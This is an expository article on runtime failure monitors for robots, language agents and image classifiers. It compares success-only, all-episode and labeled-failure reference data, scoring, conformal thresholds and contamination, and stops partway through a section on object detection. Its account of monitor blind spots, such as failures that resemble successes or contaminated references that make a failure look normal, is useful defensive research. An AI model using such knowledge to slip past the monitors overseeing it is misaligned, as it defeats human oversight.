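# Defining normal behavior for runtime monitors: successful episodes, all episodes or labeled failures

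## What a runtime monitor compares behavior against

A runtime monitor runs alongside an AI system, converts the system's inputs, internal states or actions into a number, and raises an alarm when that number passes a threshold. The system can then stop, switch to a backup or call a person. Engineers add monitors because machine-learning models seldom indicate when their outputs are wrong. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of monitors for safety-critical machines, points out that a neural network can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

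*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) describes an early monitor that runs next to a neural network that classifies images. Both receive the same image, and the combined system outputs either a class or the warning "do not know". The monitor accepts the network's answer if the activity inside the network resembles the activity that training images of that class produced. Monitors for robots and language agents make the same kind of comparison over a whole attempt at a task, and their builders have to decide which past attempts count as normal.

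### Two monitored episodes

An episode is one complete attempt at a task. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had two robot arms fold a towel using a policy, a control program that had learned the task from human demonstrations. The arms folded the towel along its short side, then the right arm folded it again along the long side. An attempt counted as a success only if the towel ended up in the bottom right corner of the table. During each attempt, the monitor repeatedly converted the latest camera images and arm positions into a score. The score mostly stayed low in successful attempts, but in one failed attempt it rose sharply when the left arm did not complete the first fold, and the monitor raised an alarm at that moment.

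Failures of language agents can be much harder to see. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) describes an airline service agent, a language model that serves a simulated customer through a fixed set of software tools. The agent looked up the customer's details and then transferred the customer to a human colleague without making the reservation change the task required. No tool returned an error, and the transcript looks like a courteous hand-off. The run failed because success on the benchmark depends on the final state of the airline's database, which still held the old booking. Instead of the politeness of the text, the monitor uses the model's activations, the numbers inside the network, just before each step. In this run, the most unusual activations came near the end.

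### A score and a threshold

Both monitors take two steps to build. The first, fitting, produces the score. Naagarajan and Streif use a simple one. They take the activations from successful runs and compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each. A new step with activations h then gets the score

z = ‖(h − μ) / σ‖ / √d

where d is the number of activations, 8,192 for the airline agent above. In words, z is the typical distance of an activation from its usual value, in standard deviations. The score of a whole run is the score of its most unusual step. Xu and colleagues got their best results from a more elaborate score. They trained a network to turn observations from successful demonstrations into random noise with a known bell-shaped distribution. An observation like those in the demonstrations lands near the center of the bell, an unfamiliar one lands far out, and the squared distance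 from the center is the score.

The second step, calibration, sets the threshold. A score of 1.4 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of ordinary episodes. Xu and colleagues fitted the towel monitor on human demonstrations, then calibrated it on thirty successful attempts by the robot itself, and they let the threshold change over the course of an episode. Naagarajan and Streif had few successful runs, so they used the same ones for both steps, leaving each run out of the reference while scoring it.

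A monitor can use different kinds of data to fit its score and to calibrate its threshold. *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector for robots that follow written instructions across many tasks, fits its score on both successes and failures, then calibrates the threshold on successes alone. Saying that a monitor "uses failure data" is therefore ambiguous unless the step is specified.

### Three kinds of reference data

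A monitor's reference data is the recorded behavior used in either step. A success-only reference contains only successful episodes. An all-episode reference contains every recorded episode, whatever its outcome. A labeled-failure reference contains successes and failures, each labeled as one or the other.

A success-only reference needs no failure labels, which is why Naagarajan and Streif call their detector "label-free". But someone still has to establish which runs succeeded before those runs can define normal, and the airline transcript shows that reading the conversation is not enough to tell whether a run succeeded. Their method relies on "trusted" runs, which are successes that an operator can recognize from what happened afterwards. This work is easier to overlook in robotics, because human demonstrations of a task are successes almost by construction. The thirty calibration attempts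 were the robot's own, however, so a person or an automated check had to determine whether the towel was folded correctly in each one.

A builder who uses all episodes as the reference can fit the score to the logs without knowing outcomes, but has to assume that failures are few and scattered. scikit-learn's *Novelty and Outlier Detection* distinguishes two problems. In novelty detection, the training data contain no outliers, and the aim is to spot unusual new cases. In outlier detection, the training data already contain outliers, and the method has to find the central mass and ignore the rest. This works only if the outliers do not form a dense cluster of their own, a condition that agent failures can violate. In the main test set of Naagarajan and Streif, 596 of 660 runs failed, most of them because the agent stopped early. With all 660 runs as the reference, stopping early would count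 as normal, and a completed booking might well look unusual.

A monitor built from labeled failures needs an outcome for every episode and enough failures to learn from. The labels can be coarse. *SAFE* marks each episode only as a success or a failure, without recording when things went wrong. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches a robot and stops it once it becomes unsafe, which records the moment of failure as well as the outcome. The resulting monitor reflects how cautious that person is. Collecting enough failures is harder than labeling them. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier project that ran a robot through about 2,000 attempts to gather failure data, and they doubt that any dataset could cover all the ways manipulation can fail.

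The terms used in the literature don't reliably show which reference a monitor uses, because sources define them differently. Scikit-learn calls detection from clean data "semi-supervised", while *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) uses that term only for detection from a mixture of labeled and unlabeled data.

### New situations and failing systems

A monitor fitted on successful episodes detects novelty by measuring how much the current episode differs from them. Operators usually want to predict failure, which is a different problem because an unfamiliar episode can succeed and a familiar one can fail. Xu and colleagues ran the towel task fifty times from each of two starting positions. In one, the towel lay flat, as usual. In the other, it was crumpled, which was rare in the demonstrations, and lay next to a blue spatula the robot had never encountered. The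 robot succeeded in 48 of the 50 runs from the first position (96%) and 29 of the 50 from the second (58%).

| | The robot succeeds | The robot fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar start** | The towel starts flat; the robot folds it twice and pushes it to the corner (48 attempts) | The towel starts flat, and the robot still does not complete the task (2 attempts) |
| **New start** | The towel starts crumpled beside a spatula; the robot folds it correctly anyway (29 attempts) | The towel starts crumpled beside a spatula; the robot does not complete the task, typically after a bad first fold (21 attempts) |

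Researchers disagree about how much the distinction matters. Xu and colleagues reason that because demonstrations are successful, a failed attempt must differ from the training data, so detecting unfamiliar behavior amounts to detecting failure. *SAFE* argues that a general-purpose robot constantly meets unseen tasks, so treating each one as a failure is too restrictive. Ferreira and colleagues reach a similar view from image recognition, where some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous. They would judge a monitor by whether it catches wrong predictions. The 29 successes with the crumpled towel support the view of *SAFE* and Ferreira and colleagues, at least when the novelty is present from the start.

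Novelty can also develop during an episode, which partly supports the case for success-only monitors. When a towel that started flat slips out of the gripper, the camera images from then on may resemble nothing in the demonstrations. The monitor can then raise an alarm without any training on failures, but only once the failure has begun to show.

Whether an input is new also depends on what it is compared with. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for a car designed for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the domain the car was designed for, while a rare European sign is inside it but may be nearly absent from the training images. Because its developers tuned it for the best overall accuracy, the detector can also fail to learn a sign that is in the training images.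 A monitor that compares inputs with those images is unlikely to flag such a sign, even though the detector will get it wrong.

Henzinger and colleagues use "failure prediction" only for errors that do not come from novelty. The broader sense, which covers the whole right-hand column of the table, fits robots and agents better, since an operator wants to know when a robot is failing, whatever the cause.

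### Measuring a monitor

We can also use the towel counts to define the usual measures. Suppose a monitor detected only the new starting position, and did so perfectly. It would flag all 50 attempts with the crumpled towel and none of the 50 with the flat one. Of the 100 attempts, 23 failed and 77 succeeded.

| Measure | Definition | This monitor |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | Share of successful episodes that the monitor flags | 29 of 77, or 38% |
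| Recall | Share of failed episodes that the monitor flags | 21 of 23, or 91% |
| Precision | Share of flagged episodes that really are failures | 21 of 50, or 42% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall (91%) and the share of successes left unflagged (62%) | 77% |
| AUROC | Chance that a random failure scores higher than a random success, with ties counting half | 0.77 |

The first four depend on the threshold. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on how the score ranks episodes. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. It equals balanced accuracy here because this monitor gives only two different scores.

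The monitor has no information about failure, and its respectable-looking AUROC of 0.77 comes entirely from attempts with crumpled towels failing more often. Among the flat towels alone, or the crumpled ones alone, every attempt gets the same score, so the AUROC drops to 0.5. When a published AUROC pools familiar and new situations, some or all of its apparent skill may likewise come from a difference in failure rates between them.

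Unlike the other measures, precision depends on how common failures are. Naagarajan and Streif allow their monitor to flag 10% of good runs. Its precision is then 0.25 if 5% of runs fail and 0.06 if 1% do, which implies a recall of roughly 63%. In 1,000 runs with 50 failures, the monitor catches about 32 failures and also flags 95 of the 950 successes. With 10 failures, it catches about 6 and flags 99 successes. A reviewer then opens about sixteen good runs for every bad one, even though the monitor is equally good in both cases. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using the score to decide which runs a person looks at first.

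### Conformal prediction

Many of these monitors set their threshold by conformal prediction, a method that uses past scores to bound the false-alarm rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) describe the procedure in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. The designer scores n past successes, sorts the scores from low to high, and chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate α. The threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 successes and α = 10%, that is the 90th score. If the next success resembles the earlier ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together, and only ten of those places are above the threshold. The chance of a false alarm on a new success is therefore at most 10%, whatever the score measures. For α = 5%, the procedure needs at least 19 past successes,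 because with fewer the required position is past the end of the list.

That argument assumes that the old and new successes are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A threshold calibrated on flat towels therefore has no guarantee for crumpled ones. The bound also holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the false-alarm rate from any single set will differ slightly from the target. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 calibration cases and a 10% target, the actual rate typically falls between 8% and 12%. The bound covers only false alarms. A monitor that used random numbers as scores would satisfy it but catch only about 10% of failures, the same share as it flags among successes.

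Calibrating on failures bounds the rate of missed failures instead of the rate of false alarms. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) set the threshold of a driver-warning system from recorded dangerous situations, so that at most a chosen share ε of future ones passes without a warning. About 1/ε examples are enough, or 20 for a 5% miss rate. Because false alarms are not bounded, they note that a system could meet the guarantee by warning constantly, which would make it useless. Feldman and colleagues obtain the same kind of guarantee from the moments when a person stopped the robot. A conformal bound on missed failures requires labeled failures for calibration, even if the score came from successes alone.

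## What each choice of reference data can estimate

Let x be the behavior a monitor observes in an episode, S success, F failure, and q the failure rate (the share of all episodes that fail). The frequency of x among successful episodes is p(x | S), read "the probability of x given success", and its frequency among failed episodes is p(x | F). For continuous measurements such as activations, these are densities, but the algebra is the same.

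A monitor fitted on successes alone estimates p(x | S). A monitor fitted on every episode estimates the overall frequency of x, which blends successes and failures in proportion to how often each occurs:

p(x) = (1 − q) p(x | S) + q p(x | F)

An operator usually wants a different quantity, the probability P(F | x) that an episode fails given that it looks like x. Bayes' rule supplies it. Out of all episodes, a share p(x) look like x, and a share (1 − q) p(x | S) look like x and also succeed. Dividing the successes by the total gives the chance of success for an episode that looks like x, and whatever remains is the chance of failure:

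P(F | x) = 1 − (1 − q) p(x | S) / p(x)

The probability of failure is one minus the fraction of past episodes like this one that succeeded. Labeled successes and failures are enough to estimate every term on the right side of the equation.

Dividing by p(x) distinguishes behavior seen mostly in failed episodes from behavior that is rare across all episodes. A success-only monitor gives both the same score because both are rare among successes.

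### One thousand episodes

Suppose a robot attempts a task 1,000 times, with a failure rate of 28%, and its monitor can distinguish four kinds of behavior.

| Behavior | Episodes | Share of all episodes, p(x) | Share of successes, p(x \| S) | Chance of failure, P(F \| x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine success | 700 | 70% | 97.2% | 0 |
| Unusual success | 20 | 2% | 2.8% | 0 |
| Common failure | 250 | 25% | 0 | 100% |
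| Rare failure | 30 | 3% | 0 | 100% |

A monitor that flags any behavior that makes up less than 5% of all episodes catches the 30 rare failures and raises 20 false alarms on the unusual successes. It misses the other 250 failures, for a recall of 11%, because the common failure is the robot's second most frequent behavior. A monitor that flags any behavior that makes up less than 5% of successes catches all 280 failures with the same 20 false alarms, for a precision of 93%. With labels, a monitor can catch all 280 failures without flagging the unusual successes, because no similar episode failed.

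Raising the all-episode threshold to 30% would let that monitor flag the common failure here without flagging the routine successes, but only because those successes form one large group. If they were split evenly over ten tasks, each task would make up 7% of the log and the common failure would still make up 25%. The monitor would then rate the failure as more normal than any success, and any threshold high enough to flag it would also flag everything else.

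### When rare behavior is likely to fail

The success-only monitor did well in this example because no failure looked like a success. Where the two overlap, the odds of failure show what the monitor lacks:

P(F | x) / P(S | x) = [q / (1 − q)] × [p(x | F) / p(x | S)]

A success-only reference can estimate the denominator of the last fraction, p(x | S), but not the numerator. If failures are spread evenly over every possible behavior, the numerator is constant, and the odds of failure rise as p(x | S) falls. Ranking episodes by how rare they are among successes then gives the same order as ranking them by their chance of failure. An all-episode reference also gives this order, even though it includes failures, because p(x) is then a positive constant times p(x | S), plus another constant.

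When failures cluster in one behavior, a monitor fitted only to successful episodes can flag a safer behavior before a riskier one. Suppose 28% of episodes fail, and one behavior appears in 10% of successes and 50% of failures, while a second appears in 1% of each. Episodes with the first behavior fail 66% of the time, and episodes with the second fail 28% of the time. The monitor still flags the second behavior first, because it is a tenth as common among successes.

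It is easy to assume that failures are evenly spread without noticing. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, start from a common definition of anomalies as "not concentrated" and show that flagging low-density data amounts to classifying the data against a second distribution, μ. A builder could train such a classifier by labeling the recorded data "normal" and artificial points generated from μ "anomalous". Let h(x) be the density of the data at x divided by the density of μ at x. With ρ artificial points for every real one, a point at x is more likely to be real than artificial when h(x) is greater than ρ. The ideal classifier therefore draws the same boundary as a density threshold that flags points where h(x) is below ρ.

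Choosing μ therefore means assuming a distribution for anomalies. Steinwart and colleagues note that many popular methods, including nearest-neighbor density estimates, implicitly use a uniform μ. Whether that is reasonable also depends on the features, because failures spread evenly over a robot's arm positions may not be spread evenly over a network's activations. If the data are successes and μ is the distribution of real failures, h(x) becomes p(x | S) / p(x | F), and the classifier ranks episodes by their odds of failure.

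The classification view also lets a builder compare detectors without labeled anomalies, by measuring how well each one separates the test data from samples drawn from μ. A good result is weak evidence that a detector will catch real failures unless those failures resemble the samples from μ.

### Adding unlabeled logs to known successes

The formula for P(F | x) contains p(x | S) and p(x) but not p(x | F). A builder with a set of known successes and a large unlabeled log can therefore estimate everything in it except q, and q does not affect the order in which the formula ranks episodes. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, turned this into a general method. Dividing the formula for p(x) by p(x | S) gives

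p(x) / p(x | S) = (1 − q) + q × p(x | F) / p(x | S)

The left side compares the log with the known successes. The right side rises with p(x | F) / p(x | S), and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on that ratio catches the most failures at any given false-alarm rate. So the builder can train a classifier to separate known successes from the log, as if everything in the log were a failure, and use its output as the score. This works however the failures are distributed, as long as the log contains some. Flagging low density is optimal only if failures are uniform over the region that successes occupy, and Blanchard and colleagues note that it can otherwise perform arbitrarily badly.

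In the example of 1,000 episodes, p(x) / p(x | S) is 0.72 for both routine and unusual successes, and infinite for both kinds of failure. Using this ratio removes the 20 false alarms without any labeled failures, because unusual successes, though rare, are no more common in the log than among the known successes.

The method gets harder as failures get rarer. In the proof, a shortfall in separating successes from the log can turn into a loss of recall up to 1/q times as large, which is a factor of about 4 at a failure rate of 28% and 100 at 1%. Blanchard and colleagues tested the method on 18 standard classification data sets, treating one class as normal and the other as novel. They compared it with low-density flagging while varying the share of novel cases in the unlabeled data. Four of the data sets show how widely the AUROC varied:

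| Data set | Low density, normal data only | With unlabeled data, 50% novel | 20% novel | 10% novel | None novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Splice | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Banana | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Thyroid | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

Low-density flagging fails on the ionosphere and splice data, where an AUROC below 0.5 means that novel cases tended to look more typical than normal ones. In the thyroid data, novel cases are outliers, and the unlabeled data only add noise. Across all 18 data sets, the method with unlabeled data ranked higher on average when half of those data were novel, and low-density flagging ranked higher when none were. When 10% or 20% were novel, a hybrid that adds some uniformly distributed artificial points to the unlabeled data had the best average rank. If the log contains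 few failures, the artificial points dominate and the hybrid falls back on low-density flagging.

For robots and agents, the known successes must also be a fair sample of all successes. Human demonstrations are not a fair sample of a robot's own successes. A classifier trained to separate demonstrations from robot logs could score well just by detecting whether a human or the robot was moving the arm.

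The log also gives only partial information about the failure rate. Blanchard and colleagues prove that for any monitor

q ≥ 1 − (share of the log left unflagged) / (share of successes left unflagged)

The success-only monitor in the example leaves 70% of the log and 97.2% of successes unflagged, so the share of failures, q, is at least 28%, which happens to be the true value. Without further assumptions, continuous data provably can't give a useful upper limit on q, because some failures may be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from successes.

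*Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to control the average share of alarms that are false, which is one minus precision. Its procedure, AdaDetect, holds back some known successes and mixes them with the new, unlabeled episodes. It then trains a classifier to separate the remaining successes from this mixture. Because training treats the held-back successes the same as the new episodes, the number of them above a threshold indicates how many of the alarms at that threshold are false. AdaDetect needs the whole batch of new episodes before it can score any of them, so it is better suited to a daily review of logs than to stopping a robot partway through a task.

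### Hidden failures and unfamiliar successes

A success-only monitor cannot catch failures that look like routine successes. Suppose that 150 of the 250 common failures in the example do. The monitor now catches only the other 100 and the 30 rare ones, so its recall falls from 100% to 46%. Labels would reveal that 150 of the 850 routine-looking episodes failed, or 18%, but to catch any of them, a monitor using the same features must either flag all 850, with 700 false alarms, or choose among them at random. Only a new feature, such as a reading from a force sensor in the gripper, can separate these failures from the successes. Similarly, the airline agent's courteous hand-off is a failure that looks like a success to anyone who reads only the transcript. Hidden failures also weaken the estimate of the failure rate. The true rate is still 28%, but this monitor's alarms now imply only that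 it is at least 13%.

Suppose the original example also included 100 episodes of a task the robot has never tried, 80 of them successful. The success-only monitor would flag all 100, because its reference contains nothing like them. Its recall would stay at 100%, but 100 of its 400 alarms would be false, so its precision would fall from 93% to 75% and its false-alarm rate would rise from 2.8% to 12.5%. As with the monitor that flagged every crumpled towel, the alarms would not distinguish failures from successes within the new task. If an operator confirmed the 80 successes and added them to the reference, they would make up 10% of it and the monitor would stop flagging them.

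For a monitor trained on labeled failures, P(F | x) is undefined on the new task. No past episode looked like the new ones, so p(x | S) and p(x) are both zero and the formula for P(F | x) divides zero by zero. A trained classifier still outputs a number, which depends on how it extrapolates from the tasks it was trained on.

The same applies to new ways of failing at an old task. If the labels in the example covered the common failure but none of the 30 rare ones, the classifier would learn only what separates the common failure from success, and it might classify the rare failures either way. Some robot monitors score an episode by its distance from past successes minus its distance from past failures, so an episode far from both can get an unremarkable score. Labeled failures provide no evidence about kinds of failure missing from the labels, however many examples they include of other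 kinds. For this reason, Marandon and colleagues are cautious about labeled novelties, which may behave differently from the ones a detector has to find.

### Unrecognized failures in a success-only reference

A success-only reference can include failures that the success check missed. The effect of this contamination depends on whether those failures enter the data used for fitting or the data used for calibration.

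When a monitor is fitted to success-only data, contamination makes that data more like all-episode data. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (Patra and Ben Taieb, 2025) describes the result with the mixture formula above, with the share of contaminated data in place of q. Even a small share can sharply reduce recall if the failures are alike. Suppose the check in the example wrongly passes 38 of the 250 common failures. They make up just over 5% of the 758 supposed successes, so the monitor treats that kind of failure as normal, and recall drops from 100% to 11%. If the same number of failures were scattered over many kinds of behavior, each kind would stay far below 5% and the monitor would still flag them all. *IMPACT* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in time series, also describes how detectors trained on contaminated data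 tend to miss anomalies that resemble the contamination.

According to Patra and Ben Taieb, research on contamination usually considers rates of up to 20%. Reference data from language agents can easily exceed that, because failures may far outnumber successes. In the test set where 596 of 660 runs failed, a check that wrongly passed 5% of the failures would add about 30 of them to the 64 real successes, so almost a third of the reference data would be failures.

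Some scores tolerate contamination better than others. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) mixed records of cyberattacks into the normal training data of 11 detectors for a water treatment plant, in amounts from 1% to 10% of the normal data. They added no attacks to the data used to set thresholds. Detectors based on distances or local density degraded most, while methods that summarize the data as a whole, such as principal component analysis, stayed relatively stable. Performance on clean data did not predict which detectors would tolerate contamination. The distance and density detectors probably degraded more because one recorded failure gives every similar failure a close neighbor but barely changes an overall average. The experiment probably exaggerates this difference. For most of the detectors, the researchers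 split individual records at random, so the injected records and the test records could come from the same attacks.

Contaminated calibration data usually have a milder effect, which is to make false alarms rarer. In the earlier example, with 99 past successes and a 10% target, the conformal threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If five of the 99 are really failures and have the five highest scores, the threshold is also the 90th-lowest score among the 94 true successes. A new success then has a 5 in 95 chance, or 5.3%, of exceeding it. Because the threshold is too high, the monitor raises fewer false alarms than the operator allowed but misses failures it could have caught.

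Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove the general version. With n₀ true successes and n₁ failures in the calibration set,

false-alarm rate ≤ α − [n₁ / (n₀ + 1)] × (1 − α − F₁)

where α is the target rate and F₁ is the average share of the hidden failures that score at or below the threshold. Setting F₁ to 0 gives the 5.3% above. The bound exceeds α only if F₁ is greater than 1 − α, which means that the hidden failures score lower than successes do. Even if all five had the lowest scores, the bound would rise only from 10% to 10.5%.

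Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, reach the same conclusion for particle physics, where traces of a new particle can leak into data that should contain only background. In their simulation, 5% contamination reduced a nominal 5% false-alarm rate to about 0.9%. They warn that the argument holds only if the contaminating cases score high, and that it can fail if the data used to train the score are also contaminated. If those data include many copies of a failure, that failure may get a normal score.

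The cost in missed detections can be large when the target rate is low. Bashari and colleagues contaminated both the training and the calibration data of an image detector, using six sets of outliers. At a 1% target and 5% contamination, the actual false-alarm rate was 0.4%, and removing every outlier from the calibration data would have nearly doubled the number of detections. They compared several remedies:

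| Calibration data | False-alarm rate (target 1%) | Detections relative to no cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated, no cleaning | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| Highest-scoring 5% removed without checking | 3.6% | 4.2 |
| 50 highest-scoring cases checked, real outliers removed | 0.8% | 1.8 |
| 50 random cases checked, only the normal ones kept | 0% | 0 |
| All outliers removed (requires every label) | 0.9% | 2.0 |

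Deleting suspicious cases without checking them also removes unusual but normal ones, so the threshold ends up too low and false alarms exceed the target. A monitor that uses only the small clean set detects nothing, because a 1% false-alarm target requires at least 99 normal cases. The results suggest that a robot or agent operator with time to review 50 episodes would do better to review the supposed successes with the highest scores than a random sample.

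An operator may instead have a small set of verified successes and a much larger unchecked set. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines the two using a rule that adds a tolerance ε to the target false-alarm rate α. The monitor raises an alarm if the verified set alone justifies one at rate α. It also raises one if the combined set justifies it at rate α and the verified set justifies it at the looser rate α + ε. Every alarm has passed at least the looser test on verified data, so the false-alarm rate cannot exceed α + ε, however many failures the unchecked set contains. On a standard outlier benchmark, after a model had removed the most suspicious cases from the unchecked set, the rule detected almost as many outliers as a fully labeled reference set would have.

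## Image classifiers: leaving misclassified samples out of the reference

Different kinds of reference data are easy to compare in image classification because every training image has a correct label. A builder can run the trained classifier on its training set and leave the images it misclassifies out of the monitor's reference. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) ran an early direct test of whether this helps. They also measured how much detecting out-of-distribution images differs from detecting errors.

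### Two definitions of an unsafe image

An image is out of distribution if it does not come from the distribution that produced the training data. Guérin and colleagues call an image x "out-of-model-scope" if the classifier f gets it wrong, meaning f(x) ≠ Ω(x), where Ω(x) is the true label. Whether an image is out of distribution depends only on the data, but retraining the classifier can change whether it is out of model scope. Researchers build much the same monitors to detect both kinds of image and differ mainly in which alarms they count as correct.

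The out-of-model-scope definition is also easier to apply. Guérin and colleagues brightened test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, trucks and ships. Their network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. These results don't establish how bright an image must be to count as new, but anyone with the labels can check which predictions are wrong.

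The example also shows both ways that novelty and error can differ. At a factor of 2, the network still classifies four out of five altered images correctly, so a monitor that rejects them all discards correct predictions. These images are like the crumpled towels that the robot folded anyway. The network also misclassifies 6.3% of the unaltered images, which a novelty monitor is supposed to accept. These errors are like the flat towels that the robot didn't fold.

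We can calculate from the accuracies how well a perfect novelty detector would find errors. Suppose the test set contains every original image and one brightened copy of each, and the detector flags exactly the brightened copies.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy on brightened images | Recall for errors | Precision for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 76% | 20% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 91% | 62% |

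### Testing a perfect novelty detector

Guérin and colleagues ran this kind of test on a larger scale, using the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (house numbers). They paired each with nine shifted datasets. Three contained classes the network had never seen, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors. With two network designs, the 27 shifted datasets gave 54 test scenarios.

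Unseen classes are the best case for a novelty detector, because the network cannot classify these images correctly and every alarm is justified. Even there, the perfect detector's median recall was below 93%, because it missed every error on familiar images. Its recall was generally lower for altered and adversarial images, and its precision was lower too.

These figures also depend on how many images from unseen classes the test set contains. Suppose only 1% of the images a deployed classifier receives belong to unseen classes, and it gets 6.3% of the rest wrong. In 10,000 images, it makes 100 errors on unseen classes and about 624 on familiar ones. A perfect novelty detector would then catch only 14% of all errors.

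A novelty test could still be useful if the monitor that scored best on it was also the best error detector. To check, Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors on both tasks. Two used features, the activations in the network's last layer before classification. One of these was Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image lies from the average of each class, and the other was Outside-the-Box, the early monitor by Henzinger and colleagues. The other four monitors used the network's output scores. They included softmax confidence, the probability the network assigns to its chosen class.

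The monitors ranked differently for finding errors than for finding novelty. Outside-the-Box had the highest recall for errors but not for novelty. The benefits of clipping unusually large activations were also clearer when the task was to find errors. The comparison reports statistical significance rather than the size of each difference, so it shows that the order changes but not how much a builder would lose by choosing the wrong monitor.

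### Removing misclassified training images

The removal experiment used only Outside-the-Box, so it gives no effect sizes for the other five monitors. In the simple version that Guérin and colleagues tested, the monitor records the smallest and largest value of each feature among the training images of a class. These limits form a box, and the monitor flags a new image if its features fall outside the box for the predicted class. They chose it because it requires no separate threshold.

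One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, or about 0.25%. A box is unusually sensitive to even this little contamination because a single extreme image can move a boundary. In a two-dimensional projection of the features, many of the misclassified images lay far from the rest of their class, and leaving them out made the boxes much smaller.

| Images used to fit the boxes | Mean recall for errors | Mean precision for errors |
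|---|---|---|
| All training images | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Correctly classified images only | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The averages cover all 54 scenarios. Recall rose slightly but consistently (p = 2.6 × 10⁻⁹). Precision fell slightly, also consistently (p = 0.0016), although the drop is too small to show after rounding.

Recall could not have fallen, because removing points can only shrink a box or leave it unchanged, so the new monitor flags everything the old one did and perhaps more. The change in precision is more informative. It was small, which means the extra alarms were not mostly false. However, a stricter threshold on an ordinary monitor also raises recall, and the experiment did not compare the two monitors at the same false-alarm rate. The result supports leaving out known errors as an easy precaution, but it doesn't show that doing so makes a monitor much better at ranking images by risk.

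Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied the same precaution to a network that locates runways in images from a landing aircraft. They fitted a box monitor on the features of correct detections only. They compared it with a novelty monitor that checks whether an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges are within the usual range for training images. Their results, converted to recall and false-alarm rate, include the following:

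| Test images | Share with errors | Novelty monitor: recall / false alarms | Box monitor: recall / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Medium fog | 26% | 76% / 79% | 22% / 12% |
| Light noise | 32% | 100% / 100% | 12% / 17% |
| Heavy blur | 62% | 100% / 100% | 21% / 40% |

Within each row, the novelty monitor's recall and false-alarm rate are almost equal, so it does little better than random flagging. As with the crumpled towels, pooling the rows would make it look much better, because it flags corrupted images more often and the classifier misclassifies more of them.

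The box monitor does somewhat better than chance on normal images and in fog, but worse than chance under noise and heavy blur. One possible reason is that it checks the features of each detection, so it may have nothing to check when the network finds no runway. Dario and colleagues recommend using the novelty monitor first, to remove clearly corrupted images, and the box monitor on the rest. On normal images, using both monitors caught 35% of errors but rejected 25% of the images that the network handled correctly.

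### Choosing the threshold from labeled errors

Guérin and colleagues suggested that misclassified images should not count as normal when setting a threshold either, but did not test this. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) studied the related question of which labeled errors help to set a threshold. They tested four types of monitor on the same three image datasets and the same kinds of shift. Every calibration set contained familiar images, labeled by whether the network had classified them correctly. Some sets also contained examples of the shift the monitor would face, examples of eight other shifts, or both.

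Thresholds worked best when the calibration set included the shift the monitor would face and no other shifts. When that shift was unavailable, adding the other eight did not reliably help. Familiar images alone gave a better balance between recall and false alarms if the threshold was chosen to maximize that balance directly. Dang and colleagues suggest that mixing unrelated shifts spreads out the scores of both correct and incorrect predictions, which moves the threshold away from the best value for any one shift. Adding labeled failures from unrelated shifts can therefore make a monitor worse.

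### Missed people in ordinary photographs

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) report a larger gap between success-only and labeled references in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*. They monitored YOLOv8, a network that draws boxes around objects, and labeled an image unsafe if the network missed at least one person. They fitted three standard novelty scores to the features of safe images only, and trained their own monitor, KGFP, on about 58,000 images labeled safe or unsafe.

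KGFP also uses a second network, DINO, which learned general visual features from unlabeled images. Two small networks convert YOLOv8's and DINO's features into two lists of 64 numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the lists. Training makes the angle small when YOLOv8 has found everyone and large when it has missed someone.

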